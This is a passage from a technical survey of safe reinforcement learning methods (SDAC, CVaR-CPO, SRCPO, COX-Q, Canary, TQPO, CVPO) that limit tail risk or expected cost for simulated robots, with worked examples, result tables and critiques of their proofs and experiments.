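The tests of tail limits used four Safety Gym tasks, in which a point robot or a car had to reach goals or press buttons. The comparison now included CVPO and again used five seeds. At α = 0.25, SDAC met the limit in every task, and its rewards ranked in the middle or upper part of the group. The next-best method had on average 1.78 times as many violations. At α = 1, SDAC's average cost settled close to the limit in three tasks and above it in the fourth.

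SDAC differs from OffTRC in its distributional critics and in how it estimates the effect of a new policy. OffTRC reweights stored actions, while SDAC samples actions from the new policy and evaluates them with the critic. Kim and colleagues attribute SDAC's advantage to the distributional critics, but in the task used for their ablation, those critics helped reward, while safety depended on how SDAC evaluated new actions. When only the distributional critics were added to OffTRC, reward was about as high as SDAC's, but cost settled above the limit. When only SDAC's estimation method was added, cost fell quickly, but reward was the lowest of the variants.

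SDAC took 8.0 hours to train on the point-robot goal task, compared with 2.6 for CPO, 4.9 for OffTRC, 19.1 for WCSAC and 47.4 for CVPO. The computation needed for gradient integration grows with the square of the number of limits, but this has little effect when there are only three limits.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the Mini-Cheetah's limits with penalties in the reward and searched 63 sets of penalty weights. Policies trained with the five best sets had trouble keeping body height within its limit. However, the search selected weights for task reward rather than for meeting the limits.

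### Limiting the CVaR of the learned distribution

Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit CVaR itself. Their method, CVaR-CPO, combines a trust region with a Lagrangian weight and estimates the tail from quantiles. It relies on the formula in which CVaR is the minimum over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α. For a fixed threshold η, the CVaR limit becomes a limit on an average:

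E[max(C − η, 0)] ≤ α(ℓ − η)

The average covers only the part of each episode's cost that exceeds η. Whether a new cost adds to this excess depends on the cost already accumulated in the episode. If η is 12 and there is no discounting, a new cost of 5 adds 3 to the excess if the robot has already accumulated 10, but nothing if it has accumulated no cost so far.

The state therefore has to include the remaining budget e, which starts at η and changes at each step by

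eₜ₊₁ = (eₜ − cₜ)/γ

The division by γ compensates for the smaller weight of later costs. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) had already added the running cost to the state for the same reason. With the budget in the state, a critic can predict the excess directly, which removes the gap in TRC's surrogate. For the ten atoms above and η = 12, only the top atom exceeds the budget, so the average excess is 14/10 = 1.4. At α = 0.2, the CVaR is 12 + 1.4/0.2 = 19, the same as before.

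*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts CVaR-CPO to learn from stored data. Its method, VIA, keeps the atoms in order by design, as CVaR-CPO does. If the atoms were trained separately, the 70% atom could end up above the 80% atom. VIA's network instead predicts a starting value and a series of non-negative increases, so each atom is at least as large as the one before.

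After each round of episodes, VIA counts how many had a cost of at least η. It raises η if that fraction is above α and lowers it if the fraction is below α. Setting η this way doesn't rely on a critic trained partly on data from old policies.

For the same reason, VIA adjusts its Lagrangian weight without the critic, and this adjustment doesn't track CVaR. The policy update pushes down the atoms above the budget, but the weight on this term rises only when η plus the average cost exceeds the limit ℓ. In the ten-atom example with η = 12, that sum is 17, below the CVaR of 19. For delivery robot B at α = 1%, η can settle just above 0 and the average cost is 1, so with a limit of 2 the weight would keep falling even though the CVaR is 100.

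In simulated navigation, VIA reached the goal in 98.3% of trials, compared with 76% for CVaR-CPO and 90% for a Lagrangian method that limits only expected cost. For each trained network, He and colleagues then computed every action it could produce under a bounded sensor error. VIA's actions stayed within the safety margins in 99.1% of the states tested. They attribute this to its CVaR training, but TD3, the algorithm VIA builds on, reached 98.4% with no cost limit, and CVaR-CPO had the lowest figure of the seven methods, at 94.1%.

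### Spectral risk and a proof of convergence

CVaR gives equal weight to the worst episodes and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure allows any set of weights that never decreases from the best episodes to the worst. For example, if the ten atoms above have weights of 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19%, their spectral risk is 8.50. If a new policy changed the two highest atoms from 12 and 26 to 19 each, CVaR at α = 0.2 would stay at 19, but the spectral risk would fall to 8.36.

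*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for such limits called spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization (SRCPO). It approximates the weights with a step function of M levels. The risk is then the minimum, over M − 1 thresholds, of an average plus a constant, just as CVaR is a minimum over the single threshold η. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

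SRCPO splits the problem in two. The inner problem is to find the best policy for fixed thresholds, under the resulting limit on an average. Its state includes the cost so far and the current discount γᵗ, so the change in risk between two policies is exactly a sum of advantages. The outer problem is to find the best thresholds. SRCPO keeps a probability distribution over possible thresholds and shifts it toward those whose policies earn high reward without breaking the limits.

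Under Theorem 5.3, the inner procedure converges to an optimal policy if the sets of extended states and actions are finite, the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, the learning rate decreases suitably, and at least one policy meets the limits with some margin. Under Theorem 6.3, the distribution over thresholds also converges to optimal thresholds if there are finitely many to choose from. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier methods for risk limits guarantee only a local optimum, which no small change can improve.

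The assumption that there are finitely many extended states is stronger than it looks, because the discount γᵗ takes a new value at every step. Even a small grid world has infinitely many extended states unless episodes have a maximum length, and even then the number can be enormous.

In their experiments, Kim and colleagues removed the accumulated cost from the network inputs of both SRCPO and CVaR-CPO to make the comparison fair to methods without an extended state. The tested version of SRCPO therefore lacks the information that its proof requires, and CVaR-CPO lacks a central part of its design.

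With that change, they compared SRCPO with SDAC, CVaR-CPO, a distributional WCSAC and two other risk-limiting methods. They used four navigation tasks with one limit each and two walking tasks with three each, ran five seeds, and set a CVaR limit on the worst quarter of episodes. SRCPO earned the most reward among the methods that met the limits in every task. WCSAC earned more in the navigation tasks but exceeded the limits.

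Another test compared policies trained under different risk measures but with similar average costs, running each for 500 episodes. The gap between the median and 99th-percentile cost was largest under CVaR and smaller under measures that put more weight on the very worst episodes.

### Few episodes in the tail

An estimate of average cost uses every episode in a batch, but an estimate of CVaR at α = 0.02 uses only two episodes out of a hundred. If both included the same harmless turn, an update based on them would steer the policy away from that turn, and the other 98 episodes would do little to correct this. Tangri and Calliess call such gradients fragile and give this as a reason to use the mean and variance of the full batch instead.

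A distributional critic eases the problem because it learns from every step and generalizes between similar states, but it cannot learn from costs that never occurred. If 1% of episodes end in disaster, about 37% of batches of 100 episodes contain no disasters. The critic also represents the tail coarsely. At α = 0.25, about six of SDAC's 25 atoms describe the tail, and at α = 0.02, only half of one atom does.

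*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) addresses a related problem, raising the reward of the worst episodes. A pure CVaR method wastes data because it ignores episodes that went well. The paper adds a second objective, a single quantile of the return, which has a step-by-step update that can use all the data.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models rare high costs with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. In principle, a fitted curve can extend beyond the worst cost observed so far. The estimate depends on an assumed tail shape, but that shape suits extremes better than a normal distribution does.

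Another response is to use the tail only to set how much weight the controller gives to safety. *Residual Whole-Body Control for Contact-Aware Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Phase-Conditioned Motion Priors* describes a humanoid controller whose quantile critic estimates CVaR to set this weight. The policy update lowers expected cost, because the direct gradient of CVaR is intractable. A high CVaR therefore makes the controller more cautious in general, but the update does not specifically target the actions that cause the worst outcomes.

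### Correcting optimistic cost estimates

A policy trained to lower predicted cost will favour actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, which uses the atoms to counter this bias. It pools the atoms of several cost critics, sorts them and discards the lowest few. Dropping the lowest two of the ten atoms above would raise the estimated mean from 5 to 6.25. For reward, where the danger is overestimation, COX-Q discards the highest atoms instead.

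COX-Q learns from stored data with a Lagrangian weight and applies a trust region to exploration rather than to the policy update. While gathering data, it shifts the policy's average action, and a KL limit δ sets how far. Where predicted cost is below the cost limit ℓ, COX-Q moves in the direction that raises predicted reward fastest, but shortens the step if it would push predicted cost over ℓ. For example, if predicted cost is 8, ℓ is 10 and a full step would add 4, it takes half a step. Where predicted cost is already above ℓ, it looks for a direction that raises reward without raising cost.

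COX-Q also adjusts δ according to recent costs. The rule as printed shrinks δ when costs are low and enlarges it when they are high. Li and colleagues describe the opposite behaviour, so the printed rule probably contains a sign error.

COX-Q was trained with ten seeds on four running tasks with a speed limit and five navigation tasks. In the running tasks, it learned faster than CPO-style and Lagrangian methods that discard old data, and cost during training stayed near or below the limit. In the navigation tasks, discarding atoms could hold back learning because costs and rewards were rare, so COX-Q kept all the atoms and used a cautious CVaR estimate for the policy and the weight. Its rewards matched or exceeded those of the other methods that reuse data, and its costs settled below the limit.

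Costs in the navigation tasks exceeded the limit early in training, when the critics still underestimated cost. The exploration rule could not prevent this because it relies on the same predictions. Removing the rule made little difference in these tasks, and Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost is the main bottleneck where costs are rare.

They also tested COX-Q in simulated traffic, with 2,000 test drives per scenario. ORAC, the closest competitor, also explores optimistically but does not limit the cost of exploration. In these tests, it used the same pooled critics as COX-Q. CAL is a Lagrangian method with deliberately high cost estimates. The last column shows the total number of collisions and departures from the road during training in all three scenarios.

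| Method | Collisions, overtaking | Collisions, intersection | Collisions, T-junction | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian soft actor-critic | 194 | 33 | 55 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 | 3,958 |
| ORAC with pooled critics | 97 | 18 | 28 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 | 4,582 |

During training, COX-Q had fewer than half as many unsafe events as ORAC, but more than CAL. ORAC's low collision count in overtaking is misleading because ORAC ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 drives, while COX-Q never did. Each method trained only once per scenario, so the small differences in collisions between COX-Q and ORAC could be due to chance.

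## Limiting the probability that total cost exceeds a budget

Canary enforces the probability limit P(C > ℓ) ≤ α by imposing a stricter condition on the mean and variance of the cost return, so it doesn't need to estimate the tail from a few bad episodes. Tangri and Calliess (2026) first presented the method as VaR-CPO in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, and later revised and renamed it.

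### A margin of seven standard deviations

Canary relies on Cantelli's inequality, as ASCPO does, but applies it to the total cost of an episode. The margin between the mean cost μ and the budget is ℓ − μ, so a policy with μ below ℓ meets the probability limit if

σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²) ≤ α

Multiplying by the denominator and collecting the σ² terms gives (1 − α)σ² ≤ α(ℓ − μ)². Dividing by α then gives Canary's limit:

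(1/α − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ ≤ ℓ

The second condition is necessary because squaring ℓ − μ removes its sign. With α = 0.02, a budget of 150, a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 5, the left side of the first condition is 49 × 25 = 1,225 and the right side is 2,500, so the condition holds even though the average episode is 50 over budget.

Taking square roots shows how much room the limit requires:

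μ + √(1/α − 1) · σ ≤ ℓ

At α = 0.02, the square root is 7, so the budget must be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean. If costs were normally distributed, 2.05 would be enough. For a mean of 80 and a budget of 100, Canary requires a standard deviation of at most 2.9, whereas the normal formula allows up to 9.8. Canary's limit is valid for any distribution and, unlike ASCPO's confidence, does not depend on the size of the variance.

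The factor of 7 is also the largest number of standard deviations by which CVaR can exceed the mean at α = 0.02, so a policy that meets Canary's limit also keeps its CVaR within the budget. Canary's limit therefore depends on the size of overruns, while a probability limit depends only on how often they occur. At α = 1%, delivery robot B meets the probability limit with a budget of 1, but it could meet Canary's only with a budget of at least 100, the full cost of a bad episode. The added strictness is useful if worse crashes do more harm, but unnecessary if all overruns are equally bad.

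### Turning the squared cost into a sum

To predict the variance of a new policy, Canary needs the expected squared cost return, E[C²]. TRC's surrogate for this quantity leaves out the effect of earlier costs. Canary corrects this by adding the cost so far, yₜ, to the state. Without discounting, a step with cost cₜ raises the square of the running total by

cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ

The table shows these contributions for an episode with a total cost of 10.

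| Step t | Cost cₜ | Cost so far yₜ | Contribution | Squared total after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 45 | 49 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 51 | 100 |

With discounting, yₜ is the discounted cost so far, step t contributes γ²ᵗcₜ² + 2γᵗyₜcₜ to C², and the state also includes γᵗ. With or without discounting, E[C²] is the average of a sum over steps, so CPO's surrogate works for it. The surrogate's error shrinks with the square of the policy change, as it does for the mean.

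Replacing σ² with E[C²] − μ² turns the limit into G(π) ≤ 0, where

G(π) = (1/α − 1) · E[C²] + 2ℓμ − μ²/α − ℓ²

The μ² term is the square of an average, so it cannot be written as a sum of per-step costs, even in the extended state. Canary therefore handles it separately, by squaring CPO's surrogate for μ.

### Choosing an update

Canary uses linear approximations of reward, μ and G to choose one of three updates, all within the trust region:

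1. If some policy meets both μ ≤ ℓ and G ≤ 0, Canary maximizes reward subject to both.
2. If some policy meets μ ≤ ℓ but none meets both, it minimizes G while keeping μ ≤ ℓ.
3. If no policy meets μ ≤ ℓ, it minimizes the mean cost.

A backtracking line search then shortens the step if necessary. The third case cannot use G, because above the budget G can fall as the mean rises. VaR-CPO used a simpler rule, switching to CPO's update with a limit on mean cost whenever the mean reached the budget. That update still tries to increase reward if a step can meet the limit.

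Cantelli's inequality can also show that a policy breaks the probability limit. At α = 0.02, a violation is certain if the policy's mean cost is more than σ/7 above the budget. Tangri and Calliess prove that the first two updates keep the new policy's mean from exceeding this threshold if its standard deviation is large enough. This guarantee is weak because it only rules out violations that can be proved from the mean and variance alone. A policy whose mean equals the budget is within the threshold but may go over budget in half of its episodes.

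### A bound that becomes infinite

Like CPO's theorem, Theorem 4.1 bounds how far errors in the surrogates can take a new policy past the limit. It covers the first kind of update:

G(πₖ₊₁) ≤ K · [ (1/α − 1)ε₂ + 2ℓε + (2ε/α)(μ(πₖ) + ε/(1 − γ)) ]

where K = √(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage for the cost return, and ε₂ is the same quantity for the squared cost return. K, the factor in CPO's bound, is about 1,400 when δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

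The bound is very loose. Suppose α = 0.02, the budget is 10, the current mean is 5, ε is 0.01 and ε₂ is 0.1. The expression in brackets is then 11.1, so G could reach about 15,500. If the mean stayed at 5, the standard deviation could be almost 18, and Cantelli's inequality would guarantee only that at most 93% of episodes go over budget, rather than the intended 2%.

The experiments do not discount costs, so γ = 1 and K is infinite. Theorem 4.1 therefore does not bound how far Canary could have exceeded its limit in the tests. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that the bound loosens without limit as γ approaches 1. A bound that sums errors over a fixed number of steps, as SCPO's does, would be finite but would grow with the square of the episode length.

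### Noise under strict limits

The stronger theoretical argument for Canary concerns noise. An algorithm has to estimate how far a policy is from its limit and which changes would move it closer. Tangri and Calliess compare three ways of making these estimates by their relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value.

An indicator estimator counts the episodes that go over budget, so only those contribute. A CVaR estimator uses the worst fraction α of episodes. The Cantelli estimator uses the cost and squared cost of every episode with nonzero cost. For each estimator, the relative variance is inversely proportional to the expected number of contributing episodes. The table gives that number for a batch of 500 episodes, assuming that every episode has some cost and that the policy goes over budget half as often as the limit allows.

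| Estimator | α = 2% | α = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR | 10 | 1 |
| Cantelli | 500 | 500 |

In this example, the indicator's estimate of the distance to the limit is typically off by 44% of the true distance at α = 2%, and by 141% at α = 0.2%. With the stricter limit, the estimate would often be too inaccurate to show whether the policy complies.

The Cantelli estimator has an advantage only if the fraction of episodes with any cost is larger than α. Otherwise, the CVaR estimator uses the same episodes, as it does for Robot B at α = 1%. The proof also assumes that contributing episodes do not become much more uneven as α shrinks, that the terms in μ and E[C²] do not nearly cancel, and that the policy stays a proportionate distance from its limit. Without the last assumption, a CVaR estimator can sometimes measure the distance to the limit accurately even at a small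 α if costs have a maximum, but its estimate of which changes would help still becomes noisier.

The proof covers estimates computed directly from sampled episodes, but Canary estimates its gradients with critics. With critics on a small grid task, the relative variance of the indicator and CVaR estimates still grew as α fell, while that of the Cantelli estimates stayed flat.

The Cantelli estimator has low noise, but it measures a stricter limit than the designer wants. *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) describes a similar trade-off. Gradients for the probability that a whole episode stays safe are unbiased but very noisy when episodes are long. A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps gives less noisy gradients but excludes some policies that meet the probability limit.

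Chen and Paternain propose limiting the expected number of windows of consecutive steps that contain an unsafe step. One-step windows limit the expected number of unsafe steps, and a window as long as the episode limits the probability that the episode contains any. Intermediate windows are meant as a compromise, but they can be stricter than both. In a 100-step episode with windows of length ten, a single unsafe step near the middle counts ten times because it falls within ten windows. Their algorithm avoids most of this problem by using windows only to reward safe behaviour and adjusting the Lagrangian weight according to whether whole episodes were safe. In six simulated tasks, it balanced reward and safety better than using one-step or whole-episode windows.

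### CPPO and the other methods in the comparison

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary against four other methods. PPO has no cost limit. For CPO, they used an indicator cost of 1 for each episode over budget. CVaR-CPO limits CVaR using a learned distribution of costs, and CVaR Proximal Policy Optimization (CPPO) limits it using sampled episodes and a Lagrangian weight.

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, designed CPPO for a different purpose. They wanted policies that would still earn reward if the environment changed or the robot's sensors were noisy. Their version has no separate cost and instead requires the worst fraction α of episodes to earn at least a minimum average reward. With a trial threshold η, each episode that earns a reward return R incurs a penalty proportional to

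max(η − R, 0) / α

The penalty applies to every action in the episode, including harmless ones. After each round, CPPO resets the minimum to the average reward of the worst episodes from that round, using a fraction larger than α. For example, it might require the worst 10% of new episodes to earn at least as much on average as the worst 20% of the previous round. Because the minimum changes with the policy, CPPO aims to improve the worst episodes but does not enforce a fixed minimum reward for them.

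CPPO had a higher average reward than PPO on all five simulated robots tested, with ten seeds each. The largest relative gain was on the swimmer, where CPPO averaged 182 and PPO averaged 122. On the other four robots, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation of PPO's results. These tests measured reward, so they do not show whether CPPO can keep a cost within a budget. Tangri and Calliess used a version with a fixed limit on the CVaR of total cost for keeping within a budget.

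### Safety gained and reward lost

The comparison used three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, and its cost is the energy it uses. In PointGoal, a point robot travels to targets among hazardous areas. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. The budgets were 150, 100 and 5.5, respectively. All three tasks used α = 0.02 and 30 seeds per method.

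The table gives averages over the second half of training. A seed counts as safe if at most 2% of its episodes in that period went over budget.

| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Safe seeds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO with indicator cost | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
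| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO with indicator cost | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO with indicator cost | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.00 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
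| IcyLake | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate in every task and was safe in 82 of 90 runs, compared with 42 for CVaR-CPO. It still had some violations, although the original presentation of VaR-CPO reported none during training where the limit was achievable.

In exchange, Canary earned 60% less reward than CPO in EcoAnt, 67% less in PointGoal and 30% less in IcyLake. Compared with PPO, which ignored the budget, it earned 94% less in EcoAnt and PointGoal and a third less in IcyLake. CVaR-CPO was the closest competitor in PointGoal, with the same share of safe seeds as Canary and a higher average reward, though the difference in reward was within the uncertainty.

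The strongest evidence for Canary comes from EcoAnt, where no other method was safe in more than one run. The cost there is energy use, which suits Canary best because every episode uses some. But Canary's violation rate was only a tenth of what the limit allowed, so a less cautious method might have earned more reward and still complied. A fairer test would adjust each method's α until all had the same actual violation rate, then compare rewards.

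CPPO performed poorly even though it was the only method whose settings Tangri and Calliess chose by a search. In IcyLake, all 12 combinations of settings left between 32% and 37% of episodes over budget. In EcoAnt, a stronger penalty helped at first, but the violation rate never fell below about twice the limit, and even stronger penalties destabilized training.

Tangri and Calliess attribute Canary's reliability partly to its less noisy estimates. To test this, they divided the second half of each run into 12 blocks, measured how much the violation rate varied between them, and subtracted the variation expected from chance. Canary's rate varied least in all three tasks. In EcoAnt, its standard deviation was 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.42 for CPO. But Canary's average rate was much lower, which leaves less room for variation. As a percentage of the average rate, the standard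 deviation in EcoAnt was 70% for Canary and 14% for CPO. Canary's relative variation was also higher than CPO's in IcyLake and about the same in PointGoal. Its reliability therefore seems to come more from its wide margin than from steadier training.

### Where the caution comes from

Tangri and Calliess divide Canary's caution into two parts. Inequality slack arises because Cantelli's inequality covers the worst possible distribution, while real costs are usually less extreme. Optimizer slack arises when training produces a policy that is safer than Canary's strict limit requires.

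In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended without meeting Canary's own limit, so all of the caution came from inequality slack. The budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, short of the required 7. Cantelli's inequality therefore guarantees only that at most 2.6% of episodes in EcoAnt and 3.8% in PointGoal go over budget, so Canary's low violation rates were not guaranteed to be below 2%. When Canary could not meet its limit, its updates also did not take reward into account, which may explain part of the reward it lost. In IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs ended inside the limit, so both kinds of slack contributed.

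A designer could recover some reward by choosing a larger α than required. In another IcyLake test, with a budget of 15 and 500 seeds, the violation rate settled between a quarter and a half of α. An α of 4% to 8% might therefore produce a rate near 2%, but the designer would have to confirm this by running the policy.

The same measurements show that a normal distribution can badly underestimate the far tail. It would put the violation rate on the order of one in a billion for EcoAnt and one in ten million for PointGoal. The actual rates were about 2 million times higher for EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher for PointGoal.

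These ratios overstate the danger of using a normal formula at α = 2%. The formula then places the budget 2.05 standard deviations above the mean cost. By Cantelli's inequality, the cost exceeds that point at most 19% of the time under any distribution, so the formula can understate the risk by a factor of about ten at most. Errors by factors of thousands or millions can arise only with far stricter limits. A tenfold error would still matter for a method such as TRC, in which Kim and Oh assume normal costs.

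Heavy tails also weaken the argument about noise. In PointGoal, about one episode in 90 went over budget, which by definition means its cost was at least 5 standard deviations above the mean, so those episodes alone would account for at least a quarter of the variance. The Cantelli estimator uses every episode, but a batch with no overruns will still make the policy look safer than it is.

### Limiting the quantile directly

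Another approach is to estimate the value at risk directly, despite the noise in the estimate. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2025) does this with tilted quantile policy optimization (TQPO), a Lagrangian method built on PPO. TQPO keeps a running estimate of the cost that a fraction α of episodes exceed and adjusts the weight on cost by comparing this estimate with the budget.

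The weight naturally rises faster than it falls. Early in training, the estimate may be several times the budget, so the weight rises quickly. Costs cannot be negative, so the estimate can fall below the budget by at most the budget itself, and the weight falls slowly. The policy then stays too cautious for a long time. TQPO compensates by raising the weight more slowly and lowering it faster, depending on how often the estimate has recently been over budget. As printed, its policy update penalizes episodes with costs below the quantile instead of above it, but this is probably a sign error, since the trained policies did become safer.

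Li and colleagues compared TQPO with QCPO, an earlier method that assumes a shape for the cost distribution. They used three navigation tasks, a budget of 15 and five seeds. The table gives the results for α = 5%, where the target is to keep 95% of episodes within budget.

| Task | Within budget, QCPO | Within budget, TQPO | Reward, QCPO | Reward, TQPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles, alternating goals | 97% | 95% | 2.1 | 14.2 |
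| Random goals | 97% | 94% | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Random goals, moving obstacles | 94% | 93% | −1.4 | −0.7 |

A Lagrangian version of PPO that limited only the average cost kept fewer than 70% of episodes within budget. TQPO came much closer to the target, and it earned more reward than QCPO, but it fell slightly short of the target in two of the three tasks. The Canary experiments did not include TQPO, and TQPO's own tests used limits of 10% and 5% instead of 2%. TQPO's gradient depends on whether each episode is above or below the quantile, so it should become noisier as α shrinks, as the indicator estimator's does.

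## Replacing the constrained step with expectation-maximization

Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO) keeps CPO's limit on expected cost, μ(π) ≤ ℓ, but splits each update into two steps. It first calculates how often the agent should take each action, whether or not a network could represent the answer, and then trains the network to imitate it. CPO instead uses linear approximations to search directly for better network weights. Liu, Cen and colleagues developed the method in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

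### Success as an event to explain

CVPO draws on probabilistic inference, which reasons backward from an observed event to its likely causes. It assumes that an episode succeeds with probability proportional to exp(R/η), where R is the reward return and η is a temperature, unrelated to the trial threshold in the CVaR formula. With η = 10, an episode that earns 7 more reward than another is about twice as likely to succeed. CVPO then infers which actions the agent probably took, given that the episode succeeded.

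The probability of success under a policy π is hard to maximize directly, but any other way of acting, q, gives a lower bound on it:

log P(success under π) ≥ E[R under q]/η − KL(q, π) + a constant

Here KL measures how much the episodes produced by q and π differ. The right-hand side, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), is high when q earns a lot of reward while staying close to π. Expectation-maximization raises this bound by alternating between an E-step, which improves q with π fixed, and an M-step, which improves π with q fixed.

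An earlier method, maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), used these two steps for reward alone. CVPO adds the requirement that q have an expected cost of at most ℓ. Success still depends only on reward, so cost enters the method only through this restriction on q.

### The E-step

Let Qᴿ(s, a) and Qᶜ(s, a) be the critics' predictions of total further reward and cost if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the current policy πₖ afterwards. The E-step is

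maximize E[Qᴿ(s, a)] over q, subject to E[Qᶜ(s, a)] ≤ ℓ and KL(q, πₖ) ≤ δᴱ,

where the states come from a replay buffer, the actions come from q, and KL is an average over those states. The reward and cost are linear in the probabilities q(a | s), and the KL divergence is convex, so the problem has no inferior local optima. CPO's problem lacks this property because its unknowns are network weights.

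The standard solution puts a price λ on cost and a price η on KL divergence. In each state, q then maximizes the sum over actions of

q(a | s) · [Qᴿ(s, a) − λQᶜ(s, a) − η log(q(a | s)/πₖ(a | s))]

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the expression in brackets has the same value for every action. Solving for q gives

q(a | s) = πₖ(a | s) · exp((Qᴿ(s, a) − λQᶜ(s, a))/η) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost become more likely, and a higher temperature keeps q closer to the old policy.

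Substituting this formula back into the problem leaves only two unknowns, however large the network is:

minimize g(η, λ) = λℓ + ηδᴱ + η · E[log Z(s)] over η ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0

This dual problem is convex. The slope of g with respect to λ is ℓ minus the expected cost of q, so the minimization raises λ while q is over the cost limit. The slope with respect to η is δᴱ minus the KL divergence of q from πₖ, so the minimization likewise raises η while q is over the KL limit. Like CPO, and unlike the Lagrangian method, CVPO computes a new weight on cost at every update.

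### Three actions and a limit of 1

Suppose there is one state, the old policy chooses each of three actions with equal probability, the cost limit is 1, and η is fixed at 1. The table shows q with and without the cost term.

| Action | Reward | Cost | Old policy | q with λ = 0 | q with λ = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
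| Expected cost | | | 1.33 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| Expected reward | | | 2.33 | 3.65 | 2.00 |

The expected cost, q(B) + 3q(C), equals 1 only if q(A) = 2q(C). Substituting the formula for q gives e = 2e^(4 − 3λ), so 1 = ln 2 + 4 − 3λ and λ ≈ 1.23. The limit lowers the expected reward here because the old policy's expected cost was above it.

The KL divergence between q and the old policy is 0.037. The FSRL software library's version of CVPO uses δᴱ = 0.02 by default. With that setting, no permitted distribution would have an expected cost below about 1.09, and minimizing g would increase λ without bound. The E-step would then lower cost and ignore reward, much like CPO's recovery step.

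### The M-step

The agent needs a policy for every state, including states outside the buffer, so CVPO trains the network to reproduce q:

maximize E[log π(a | s)] with actions drawn from q, subject to KL(πₖ, π) ≤ δ

This is supervised learning in which each sampled action is a training example and q determines its weight. The trust region is necessary because the E-step's KL limit constrains only q, as *V-MPO* (2019) points out for a similar method without costs. When Liu and colleagues removed the trust region, the agent exceeded the cost limit in one task and earned less reward in two others.

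If the policy had a separate parameter for each action's probability in each state, the M-step would produce a weighted average of the old policy and q. In the three-action example with δ = 0.005, the policy would move 37% of the way toward q, and its expected cost would fall from 1.33 to 1.21. A policy that starts over the limit can therefore remain over it after an update, even if q meets the limit.

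If the old policy and q both meet the cost limit, their average does too, at least according to the critics' estimates. A neural network policy may still exceed the limit because it may be unable to represent that average. Suppose a robot can safely steer left or right around a pillar, and q gives both directions equal weight. A Gaussian policy has only one peak, so its closest fit to q centres on driving straight into the pillar. The trust region limits how far one update can move the policy towards this fit, but the M-step has no cost limit to prevent it.

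### Optimality and improvement

Theorem 1 for CVPO states that the formula for q gives the best solution to the E-step if some distribution within the KL limit has a cost strictly below the cost limit. The solution is optimal for the critics' estimates, so if they underestimate the cost of a dangerous action, q may exceed the true cost limit.

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (Yan, 2026) adds a condition that Theorem 1 needs, which is that the best η must be above zero. Otherwise the formula divides by zero, as it can in the three-action example. Each action's reward there is its cost plus 1, so every distribution with an expected cost of 1 earns the same reward of 2. When δᴱ is above 0.037, the KL limit no longer restricts the achievable reward, so the best η is zero. This should be rare when δᴱ is small, and code can avoid the division by zero by keeping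 η slightly above zero.

Proposition 1 states that the ELBO never falls from one round to the next if the condition for Theorem 1 holds in both. The proof treats the critics' predictions as the reward of whole episodes under q. But those predictions are for an agent that takes only one action from q and then returns to πₖ, so a higher prediction does not guarantee a higher reward for q. The ELBO can also rise just because the M-step brings π closer to q.

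Yan proves a more limited result. If the states, critics, η and λ all stay fixed, then exact E- and M-steps never lower the predicted value of

reward − λ · cost − η · KL(q, π)

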